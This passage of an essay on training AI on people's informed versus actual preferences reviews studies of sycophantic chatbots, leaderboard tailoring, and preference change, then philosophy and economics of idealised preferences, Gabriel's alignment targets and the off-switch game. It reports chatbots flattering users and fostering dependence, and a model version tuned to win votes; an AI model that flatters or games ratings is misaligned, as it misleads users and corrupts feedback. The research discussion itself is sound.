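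These are correlations between style and votes. If longer answers win partly because they contain more useful information, the adjustment removes some of the credit for that information along with the credit for padding. It also leaves in the effect of any style it doesn't measure, such as a flattering tone.

In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick by citing a second-place score on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, but an "experimental" chat version had earned that score. When the organisers added the released version, it placed 32nd. They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the submitted version to appeal to voters. Meta had labelled that version experimental and said that it tries out many variants. The gap suggests that a developer can gain many places by tailoring a model to voters, but the two versions may have differed in ability as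 well as style. It is also unknown how many voters would have changed their votes after checking the answers.

### How people rate flattery

Researchers can isolate the effect of flattery by controlling who receives it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four disputes, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants didn't know about that verdict, and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version,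 in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

The researchers assigned replies at random, so these differences are causal. People who used the sycophantic version also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Neither a friendlier style nor telling people that a human had written the reply significantly changed how much it swayed them, although they rated replies more highly when told a human had written them. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read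 the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

The preference for flattery was modest. The margin of error for the live chat implies that individual ratings typically varied by about 1.4 points. If so, a random person from the sycophantic group would give their chatbot a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time. But if people chose flattering replies over critical ones at that rate, training with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of flattery by nearly 40.

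People in these experiments never saw the two replies side by side, so the 59% is only a rough guide to what they would choose. A critical reply might seem more thoughtful next to a flattering one, or less pleasant. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery.

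The experiments also didn't measure informed preferences, because the researchers didn't give participants new information about the dispute and then ask them to rate the reply again. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gave some reason to think that people who felt more justified were mistaken. In the live chat, only the participant knew what had happened, and she may sometimes have been right. The experiments do show that the same reply can get a higher rating and leave people less willing to make amends, so a developer can't treat the rating as a measure of the reply's effects.

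Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The chatbots sided with the poster on 51% of 2,000 posts that the Reddit forum had condemned. Several of the chatbots are now old, and the comparison doesn't establish that training on people's approval made them behave this way, though the researchers think it probably contributed.

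### Preferences that change with use

Reward modeling assumes that people's preferences stay the same while the developer measures them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot changes whom people want to talk to.

In two laboratory experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or with another participant, a stranger. The researchers then had them talk with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference. The chatbot was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second.

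People rated the chatbot clearly above the stranger only if they had wanted a chatbot. An AI judge rated the chatbot's messages as equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted one, so the difference in people's ratings was probably due to the people themselves. Most users who give feedback have chosen to use a chatbot, so their ratings may be higher than those of people who use one because nobody else is available.

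Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose a chatbot next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to AI makes people more willing to choose it again. But in their data, the strangers seem to have had the larger effect. The share preferring a chatbot barely changed in the chatbot group, from about 68% before the conversation, but fell in the stranger group from about 62%. This comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly in between. People who talked to a stranger found the experience much less judgemental than they had expected, which could explain the fall.

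The team also reports a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would talk to about personal issues, and they could pick more than one option.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before → after | Chose a human, before → after |
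|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The last row is only a before-and-after comparison. Everyone used ChatGPT, so people might have warmed to AI that month anyway. The causal evidence comes from comparing topics. Adjusted for starting preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. The non-personal group used the same chatbot daily and its preferences hardly changed, so familiarity with ChatGPT alone doesn't explain the shift.

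Two problems call for caution. Although participants were randomly assigned, the personal group began 11 points more favourable to AI than the non-personal group. The researchers also analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because others dropped out, missed surveys or skipped daily tasks. If people who disliked telling a chatbot about their problems were more likely to quit the personal group, those who remained would look more enthusiastic than the group as a whole.

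The researchers also found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end. But they did not randomise how much validation people got, and people who like the chatbot may confide in it more, giving it more feelings to validate. Throughout the study, the researchers measured preferences by what people said they would do, which may differ from whom they turned to when they were upset.

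### Rating an answer again two days later

In the simulated shop described in the section on experiments, people lowered their ratings of bad advice when they learned how a purchase turned out. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to collect similar follow-up ratings in everyday life. They built a browser extension that detects when someone asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about a practical matter, such as shopping, travel or homework, and prompts the user to rate the conversation. If the user later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, the extension displays the conversation again and prompts the user for a new rating.

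Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

The ratings generally became less favourable. Of the five qualities tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). The reported p-value for clarity was 0.068, although all 29 changes went the same way. That p-value makes sense only if the test grouped each person's ratings, which is the right approach but means that the evidence comes from eight people rather than 71 independent judgements.

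Interviews helped explain why people changed their minds. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently emailed it to colleagues. A colleague told her that the policy had been repealed, and she confirmed this elsewhere. Her later opinion was better informed. Another participant read research papers after discussing a school project with a chatbot, and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy.

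Other changes are harder to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that an email about travel doesn't prove that someone took the trip the chatbot suggested. Homework was the subject of 69% of the conversations they captured. The study also had no comparison group that gave a second rating without a related email. One participant said that the repeated questions had made her more aware of how readily chatbots agree with people. The team can't tell how far the revisions reflect better judgement, changed expectations or *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was obvious all along.

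### Better informed, or changed by the chatbot?

A later rating is more trustworthy if the user has learned something true in the meantime, as the participant who checked the workplace policy did. But the chatbot may also have influenced the user. If a chatbot persuades someone that she was right to quarrel with her sister, she will probably still approve of its advice a month later, because she judges the advice by the view it gave her.

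Weighting long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI planned, could therefore make the problem worse. Suppose an honest chatbot satisfies 60% of its users at first and 65% after three months, while a flattering one satisfies 70% and then 80%, because its users come to depend on its approval. The flattering chatbot's lead grows from 10 points to 15. Users who tire of the flattery may also leave, and then their low ratings aren't counted.

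Preferences that change with use may be better informed. People who have never confided in a chatbot, or in a stranger, are guessing what it would be like, and they find out by trying it. In the laboratory experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who talked to the chatbot found it more supportive than they had expected. Some of the shift towards AI in the month-long study could be the same kind of learning. It could also be a growing taste for a listener who never disagrees, and asking people whom they would choose can't distinguish the two.

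A better test would be to find a false belief behind the approval and correct it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. An experimenter could show each participant how the same chatbot responds when the other person describes the conflict. If it supports that person just as warmly, the participant learns that its support for her was no evidence that she was right. If she then lowers her rating, her earlier approval rested on a mistake about the chatbot. If she keeps it, she may like being agreed with. To learn whether she already had that preference or developed it by using the chatbot, the experimenter would also need answers that some participants gave before they had used one.

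## The philosophical case for informed preferences, and the objections

If a user lowers her rating of a chatbot after learning that it agrees with everyone, most people would trust the second rating more than the first. Philosophers and economists have long argued about why informed preferences should carry more weight, and how far to take the idea. A modest version is to correct one mistake and ask the person again. Full idealisation means working out what she would want if she knew everything relevant and reasoned without error. Several of the best-known objections apply only to full idealisation.

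### The argument from mistake

A thirsty man wants to drink a glass of white spirit because he thinks it is water. His desire is real, but satisfying it would put him in hospital. Bernard Williams used a similar case, with petrol mistaken for gin, in his essay *Internal and External Reasons*. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes the opposite case, in which someone who would love pineapple if he tasted it may not want to try it, but would still benefit from eating some.

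A simple reply is that the man never wanted the liquid for itself. He wanted water and thought the glass contained it. A theory could then count only what people want as ends, without imagining anyone better informed. That explains the white spirit case, but people also make mistakes about their ends. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy for its own sake, but the puppy is really a simple robot that feels nothing. He would stop caring about it in this way if he knew what it was.

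One could also define a person's good without reference to preferences, as health or pleasure, for example. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) explains why many philosophers resist this. If a person's good had no connection with anything that motivates her, it would be hard to see why she should take an interest in it. Accounts based on informed preferences try to keep that connection while allowing that she can be wrong about what is good for her, because the standard is what she herself would want if she were informed.

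In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argued that if a person's desires are what make things good for her, there is no reason to improve those desires first. People put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time, which the watch might not show. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, anyone who wants to improve a person's desires seems to assume that some things are good for her whatever she desires.

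Sobel replies with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester has him clear his palate between samples, keeps him about equally hungry and varies the order. These steps ensure that he is reacting to the ice cream and not to his toothpaste, without assuming that one flavour is best regardless of what he likes. Information similarly lets a person's desires respond to an option as it would really be. This is a good answer for facts about the options, but it gives less support to imagining the person with a sharper mind or a calmer temper, since those changes alter the person as well as the conditions in which he judges.

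### Three accounts and one traveller

The best-known accounts differ in how they use the information, as an example from Peter Railton's work shows. Lonnie, a tourist, feels ill and craves a glass of milk, but doesn't know that he is dehydrated. According to *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016), water would make him feel better and milk worse, whatever he believes or wants.

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished *manifest* from *true* preferences in an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Lonnie's manifest preference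 is for milk, but his true preference is presumably for water, since he wants to feel better and would know that water would help. The condition about state of mind is the most debatable. Lonnie craves milk partly because he is homesick, and if he were calm he might care less about comfort than he actually does.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by *cognitive psychotherapy*. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, without praise, reward or pressure from anyone. A desire is rational if it survives this process. Lonnie would picture what milk is about to do to his stomach, and if his craving went away, it was irrational. But if he drank milk whenever he was ill as a child, the craving might survive however often he did this. It would then count as rational, though he might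 still choose water because he wants even more to feel better.

So the result depends on how Lonnie's mind happens to respond to repetition. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that Brandt's test therefore separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational ones from irrational ones. Brandt also limited the facts to those available at the time, including the science of the day. Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the date. A smoker in 1900 couldn't have learned that cigarettes cause lung cancer, so the procedure would have left his desire to smoke untouched, but smoking was just as bad for him.

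Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, used the informed self differently. A fully informed and rational Lonnie would report "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want", if he were in that self's actual position, rather than what he wants for himself. The actual Lonnie is dehydrated, and the informed Lonnie, knowing this, would want him to want water.

All three accounts probably imply that Lonnie should drink water, but they differ on whether he should ask a pharmacist what is wrong with him, which he clearly should. A Lonnie who already knew everything would have no wish to ask, so an account based on what the informed person would want for himself seems to imply that asking would do the real Lonnie no good. Philosophers call this kind of error the *conditional fallacy*, which means assessing someone's situation by imagining a change that removes what matters, in this case his ignorance.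 *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents Railton's version as an attempt to escape it. That version considers what the informed Lonnie would want his ignorant self to do, which is to go to the pharmacist.

Railton also thought that people can move towards their good without a theory. In his example, Lonnie gets ill on several trips, tries clear drinks, feels better each time and eventually comes to want them. Learning from outcomes like this resembles the hindsight ratings in the simulated shop but takes longer.

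### Preferences that information doesn't improve

Harsanyi wanted to decide what would be best for society by adding up people's informed preferences. But a sadist may know all the facts, reason perfectly and still want to hurt someone, so Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian ethics starts from goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another.

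This exclusion is a moral judgement, not a correction of mistakes. Harsanyi conceded that the excluded preferences may be a person's true ones, and that he had no general theory of which interests are legitimate. The boundary is hard to draw. Sen and Williams describe a man who doesn't want to read a certain book and wants even more strongly that a certain woman not read it, though he may bear her no malice. A rater who marks down frank answers about sex because she doesn't want strangers reading them is in a similar position. More facts might not change her choice, and the developer would still have to decide whether to count it.

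### Comparing lives from the inside

Full information is a very demanding condition when the options are whole lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the idea can't be made to work. A person choosing between two lives has to know what each would be like for her, and a description may not tell her. Someone who has never had a close friend can read a lot about friendship and still not know what having a close friend would be like. So to be fully informed, the person choosing would need to experience each life.

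She might live the lives one after another and remember them all. But then the later lives aren't the ones the actual person would have led. A life spent contentedly in one village is a different experience for someone who remembers ten years in Paris. Or she might forget each life before starting the next and regain all her memories at the end. She would then have many verdicts, each made by someone with different tastes and values, and no obvious way to decide between them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations this procedure removes help shape people's capacity to value things.

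Rosati (1995) makes a related argument in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, illustrates it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain kind of personality. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

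One reply is to stop requiring that the informed judge never err. *Against utilitarianism*, which reconstructs Sobel's argument step by step, identifies this requirement as its key premise. No other method of judging lives meets the requirement either. The paper cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, and points out that people tolerate the same imprecision when comparing ice creams. Another reply is that some pairs of lives may have no ranking. If equally well-informed versions of a person would disagree about two lives, perhaps neither is better for her.

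These replies weaken Brandt and Railton's attempt to define a person's good exactly, but they don't count against the ordinary use of information. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options, and that Rosati might accept an account that requires only what the person is capable of knowing. Murphy likewise suggests that a more modest condition might avoid the criticism. A rater comparing two answers about a cold can learn that antibiotics don't act on viruses without having to experience two different lives. The objection has more force when the question is whether to emigrate or have a child.

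### Whether the informed self speaks for the actual one

Rosati's other argument is that even if a fully informed version of someone could exist, the actual person might have no reason to listen to that version. Rosati thinks a person's good has to connect with something that person cares about, at least under what she calls ordinary optimal conditions, when the person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

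Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to know how this feels to them, and would presumably want her to be gentler. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may dismiss the advice, just as someone who hates chocolate can ignore the wishes of an imaginary self who is obsessed with it. Norlin leaves open whether real people would react this way, since that is an empirical question.

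Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include her ideals. If the blunt woman sometimes wishes she were kinder, her informed self expresses that wish. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, defends the adviser model as an account of reasons for action by arguing that the advice is closely tied to the recipient's psychology. Neither reply works for a woman who has no such ideal and would reject it on reflection.

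Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that asking the adviser, a person's informed self, what she wants for her actual self is not enough, because her answer may reflect only her own aims. Similarly, John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but his wanting this doesn't show what is good for the neighbour. Sobel even raised the possibility that an ideally informed self would find the actual person's life so limited that she would wish that person dead.

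The obvious repair, requiring the adviser to be benevolent, makes the account circular, because being benevolent towards someone means promoting her well-being, which the account was supposed to define. Shemmer looks for a constraint that avoids this circularity. He imagines an informed self who has converted to a religion when the facts permitted conversion but didn't require it. The convert would like his actual self to convert too, but can't give him a reason to. Shemmer proposes that advice should count only if it could in principle be justified to somebody the actual person has good reason to trust. He concludes that even with this limit, the account doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

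Raters have the same problem as the adviser. A rater judging an answer to a user's question may want that user to exercise more, pray, or leave her husband, and knowing more facts doesn't turn the rater's wishes into the user's. But the objection is weaker when the rater herself learns a fact and chooses again, because the preference at issue is then her own and nobody has to guess whether she would accept the new verdict.

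### Experiences that change what one values

Some information comes only with experience, and the experience may change the person who has it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul asks the reader to imagine a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand why. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. She argues that a person can't know beforehand what having a child will be like for her, and that it may change what she cares about most.

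The first difficulty is that a person can't assign a value to an outcome she can't imagine. The second would remain even if she could foresee the future perfectly. Suppose a woman prefers her life without children but, as a mother, would strongly prefer having had them. Both preferences are sincere, and each is well informed about the situation in which she would hold it. More facts won't settle which one she should act on, because what she values now conflicts with what she would value later.

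One answer is to ask other people. If most parents who were like her before they had children are glad they had them, that seems to be good evidence that she would be glad too. Paul replies that a person who decides this way sets aside her own perspective on how she wants to live. The evidence is also ambiguous, since parents may be glad partly because parenthood changed what they want. Paul suggests that people can instead decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

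Being told that viruses cause colds doesn't change anyone's values in this way, so Paul's argument doesn't undermine that kind of correction. It does matter for the ratings people give after using a chatbot for a long time, because those ratings may reflect new values as well as new knowledge.

### The same facts in different words

Velleman (1988) raised a broader objection to Brandt's definition of "good". Brandt wanted people to confront the facts in an ideally vivid way. But the same facts can be presented in numbers, stories or pictures, which move people differently, and the facts don't determine which presentation is ideal. A patient might stop wanting a drug after seeing a photograph of a rash it can cause, but still want it after reading that the rash affects one patient in a thousand.

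An experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981 shows how large such effects can be. They described a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group, told that a programme would save 200 of them, 72% chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. Another group read the same outcome described as 400 deaths, and only 22% chose the programme over the same gamble. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the first group's choices would score the programme 0.94 higher than the gamble, while one fitted to the second group's choices would score it 1.27 lower.

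This is a problem for modest correction too, because somebody has to word the correction. An experimenter can try several honest presentations and see whether the choice stays the same. It probably would for the answers about the cold, since it is hard to explain truthfully that antibiotics don't work on viruses in a way that makes a false promise of a cure look better. Where the choice keeps changing with the wording, there may be no single informed preference to find. This is the problem of constructed preferences again, and it can persist even when the rater knows all the facts.

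### Preferences adapted to circumstances

People can also adjust their wants to what they can get. Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes*, in the same volume as Harsanyi's, takes its title from the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation* and stresses that it is unintentional, unlike deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, which can be a sensible way to live. Adaptive preferences are a problem for judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, because by that measure, keeping something out of people's reach does no harm if they stop wanting it.

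Sen and Williams make a similar point about freedom in their introduction. A person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may not think of desiring it because of inexperience or social conditioning. They conclude that something can be valuable even if nobody wants it.

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cites a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. These were reports about health and not preferences, but they show how much a person's own assessment can differ from her condition.

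Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Women there earned less than men and had no prospect of promotion. Jayamma didn't seem to think this was wrong. Nussbaum responds with a list of things that everyone should be *able* to do or have, such as good health and a say in politics, whether or not they ask for them. People can then choose not to use these opportunities.

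Information helps with some adaptive preferences. A woman who accepts low pay because she thinks the law requires it may change her mind when she learns otherwise. But information may not change the preferences of someone who knows the law and has stopped hoping for more. Adaptive preferences therefore show that a corrected preference may still be a poor guide to what is good for a person, not that correcting facts is a mistake. Full idealisation may not do better, because an informed self who keeps the person's low expectations may want little for her.

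The idea of adaptive preferences can be applied too widely. A man who loses a leg and takes up swimming has adapted his preferences, but few people would call his love of swimming defective. To distinguish his case from Jayamma's, we have to judge whether the circumstances were unjust or the options poor, and we can't judge that from her choices alone.

### The dispute in economics

Economists met a version of the same problem when experiments showed that people's choices vary with order, default options and wording. Traditional welfare economists judged what was good for people by what they chose. If someone chooses cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday because the canteen has rearranged its counter, this method can't determine which is better for them.

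B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offered a way to go on using choices in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is any condition that shouldn't matter to their value, such as the order. C(X, d) is what the person chooses. They then say that x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if

for every (X, d) that includes both x and y, y is not in C(X, d)

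This means she never chooses y when she could have had x. If her choices conflict, the relation leaves x and y unranked.

They also allow an economist to discard some choices before applying the definition, but only with evidence, other than the choices themselves, that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, when the nearest cars are coming from the right. Stepping out isn't evidence that these visitors want to be hit, because they misunderstand where the danger is.

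Suppose a rater chooses the false answer about antibiotics before she learns the facts and the accurate one afterwards, regardless of which answer is shown first. If all her choices count, neither answer is unambiguously chosen over the other. If the economist discards the choices she made under a false belief, the accurate answer is unambiguously chosen. Now suppose she compares a chatty answer with a plain one, both accurate, and picks whichever is shown first. She has made no factual mistake, so the economist has no reason to discard any of her choices, and the two answers stay unranked.

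Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise a bolder use of the same idea in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that much behavioural economics treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a shell of psychological errors that the economist must see through. They ask what evidence there is that this inner agent exists. They imagine a canteen customer whose reasoning, attention and self-control are perfect but whose psychology is otherwise unchanged. He may still want cake more when it is placed at the front. He hasn't misjudged anything, because his desires simply depend on what he sees, and he can't work out which desire is the real one even by reasoning flawlessly.

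Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that we can correct preferences without assuming an inner agent, using only claims about what a person would choose if she hadn't made a particular mistake. That seems right about particular mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel can discard the choices of the visitor looking the wrong way without supposing that she has settled preferences about everything else. But the reply doesn't justify a developer's assumption that removing every bias would leave one consistent ranking of all possible answers. For some pairs of answers, such as the chatty and the plain one, a rater may be more like the customer in the canteen than the visitor.

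### The case for actual preferences

Even a correct account of someone's informed preferences doesn't give other people the right to act on them against her wishes. Harsanyi defended what he called preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants and preferences are the final test of what is good for her. Heath (1988) argues in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* that Harsanyi undermined this principle by excluding choices made rashly or in strong excitement, which made his theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. Some people take risks because they are excited, and would say that this is part of who they are.

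In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin warned that a ruler who distinguishes people's actual wishes from those of their "real" selves can ignore their actual wishes and coerce them while claiming to give them what they really want. Berlin accepted that it is sometimes right to coerce people for their own good, but he objected to pretending that they have consented because a better version of them would have.

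One objection is that appealing to informed preferences makes companies less accountable. Users can contradict a company that says they like its chatbot, but if the company says they would like it with full information and faultless reasoning, it can attribute every complaint to ignorance or poor reasoning. This problem does not arise when a user holds a specific false belief, such as one about antibiotics, because the company can state the fact and the user can check it.

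Sugden goes further in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He argues that people have good reason to want opportunities to act on whatever preferences they have, consistent or not, and that they needn't defend those preferences to anybody. This view is attractive for choices like which ice cream to buy, but harder to accept where mistakes can do serious harm. Even on this view, though, a person has grounds for complaint if a shop sells her white spirit labelled as water.

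John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that if a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back. This doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only dangerous, the officer should warn him and let him decide. The objection from autonomy applies fully to acting on a prediction of what the man would want, but hardly to warning him, and withholding the warning would show less respect for his choice.

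### How far to correct

*Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* raises the worry that once we start correcting a person's mistaken desires, there is no natural place to stop before we have replaced her with an ideal observer. The rater has learned that antibiotics don't act on viruses. The same justification applies to teaching her about their side effects, resistant bacteria and the cost of a doctor's visit, and then statistics, so that she can weigh all this properly.

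After any of these lessons, the actual rater can still pick an answer herself, explain her choice, and say that a fact doesn't matter to her. A fully idealized rater doesn't exist, so somebody else has to guess what she would have picked, and to do that they have to make assumptions about the actual rater's values that go beyond the facts.

A developer can also check whether raters' choices settle as they learn more. Suppose the share of raters who pick the false answer falls from 80% to 10% when they learn about viruses, then stays between 8% and 11% as they learn about side effects, resistance and cost. There is little reason to expect another fact to reverse the change. But suppose that on another question, whether a user should tell her children about a diagnosis, the share favouring one answer goes from 60% to 35%, then to 70% and then to 45% as raters read more. The result would then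 depend on when the developer stopped giving them information, and the developer would have to justify that stopping point by something other than the raters' informed preferences.

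## Proposals for what an AI system should be built to satisfy

Correcting a user's factual mistakes doesn't settle what a chatbot should do when the user's choices, goals and interests conflict. For example, Ruth is taking an evening history course because she wants to learn to write about the past. At ten at night, she asks a chatbot to write her essay on the causes of the First World War, which is due at nine the next morning. The chatbot also wrote her last three essays. She doesn't know that her college gives a week's extension to any student who asks.

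### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel lists six things an AI system could align with and finds a problem with each. The six would lead the chatbot to treat Ruth in different ways.

| Target | What the chatbot might do for Ruth | What it would need to know | Gabriel's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Write an essay, perhaps three times too long for the course | Her words | Literal obedience can miss what people want |
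| Expressed intentions | Write 1,500 words that she could plausibly hand in | Her words, and how people use language | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | Write it, as it did the last three times | Her past behaviour | People choose things that harm them or others |
| Informed preferences | Tell her about the extension and offer to help her plan | Her behaviour, the facts and how she makes mistakes | An informed person can still have harmful aims |
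| Interests | Coach her through writing it, even if she objects | What makes a life go well | What is good for her may wrong someone else |
| Values | Refuse to write work that she will present as her own | A set of moral beliefs | People disagree about morality, and somebody has to choose |

Gabriel illustrates the problem with following instructions with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Following intentions avoids this kind of mistake, but a very fast AI system may have to act before anyone can form an intention about the situation.

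Revealed preferences come from behaviour, which a developer can observe, but only in situations that people face. They give little evidence of what people want in emergencies, for example. People also have preferences about how others should live, and an AI system that counted these automatically could restrict other people's freedom.

A developer who wants to infer Ruth's informed preferences from her behaviour needs a filter that removes her mistakes, and her behaviour doesn't supply one. Whoever designs the filter decides what Ruth would have to know to count as informed. That might be only the extension, or also the research on how much students learn from essays they didn't write. Some philosophers would go further and call certain aims irrational, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. Gabriel finds that idea of rationality too contested to build on.

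He thinks people agree more about interests, since most accept that health, education and friendship are good for a person. But stealing can be in someone's interest without giving her a right to steal. Knowing people's interests also isn't enough to decide how to weigh one person's claims against another's, or whether future people and animals count. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* likewise discusses whether developers should consider only the user. In Ruth's case, the answer also affects her tutor and the classmates who wrote their own essays.

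A developer could choose a different target and still use reward models. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a reward function could represent any of the six targets, though it may not be the best way to encode some of them, such as norms. The data would have to change, however. To learn informed preferences, for instance, a developer could tell raters about the extension before they compare two replies to Ruth.

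### Fair principles

Gabriel favours values, because moral principles can combine the other targets. A principle might let Ruth direct the chatbot as she likes unless that harms somebody else, which gives weight to her intentions and to other people's interests. But it is hard to decide whose principles to use. Gabriel argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, evidence and reasoning probably wouldn't convince everyone else, so building it into AI would impose it on people who reject it. He therefore looks for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair, and considers three ways of finding them.

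One proposal is to start from what people already agree on, such as human rights. Rights against violence have wide support but give no guidance about Ruth's essay. Broader principles apply to more cases, but people agree less on what they require. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on words such as "fairness" but differed over what those words required.

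Another proposal is John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own position in society. Someone who might turn out to be Ruth, her tutor or a classmate would have reason to weigh all their claims. Gabriel thinks people in this position would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst off. Rawls allowed them to know general facts about society, so somebody still has to decide what those facts are, including facts about how students learn.

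The third is to combine people's views, by voting or another method. Gabriel points to theorems showing that every rule for combining rankings violates at least one condition that seems mild and reasonable. People's preferences are also often inconsistent to begin with.

Weighing people's preferences fairly and making sure those preferences are informed are separate requirements. For example, a college could give every student an equal vote on what its chatbot should do, and the students could still all be wrong about how much they learn from reading a finished essay.

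### A machine that stays uncertain

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. By preferences he means everything a person cares about over her whole future. For Ruth, that includes her hope of becoming a better writer as well as her wish to go to bed.

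A machine that is uncertain what a person wants has a reason to let her correct it, as Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). If an action is worth U to her and doing nothing is worth 0, then asking her first is worth the average of max(U, 0), provided she knows what she wants, because she will stop the machine whenever U is negative. That average is never lower than what the machine could expect from deciding for itself.

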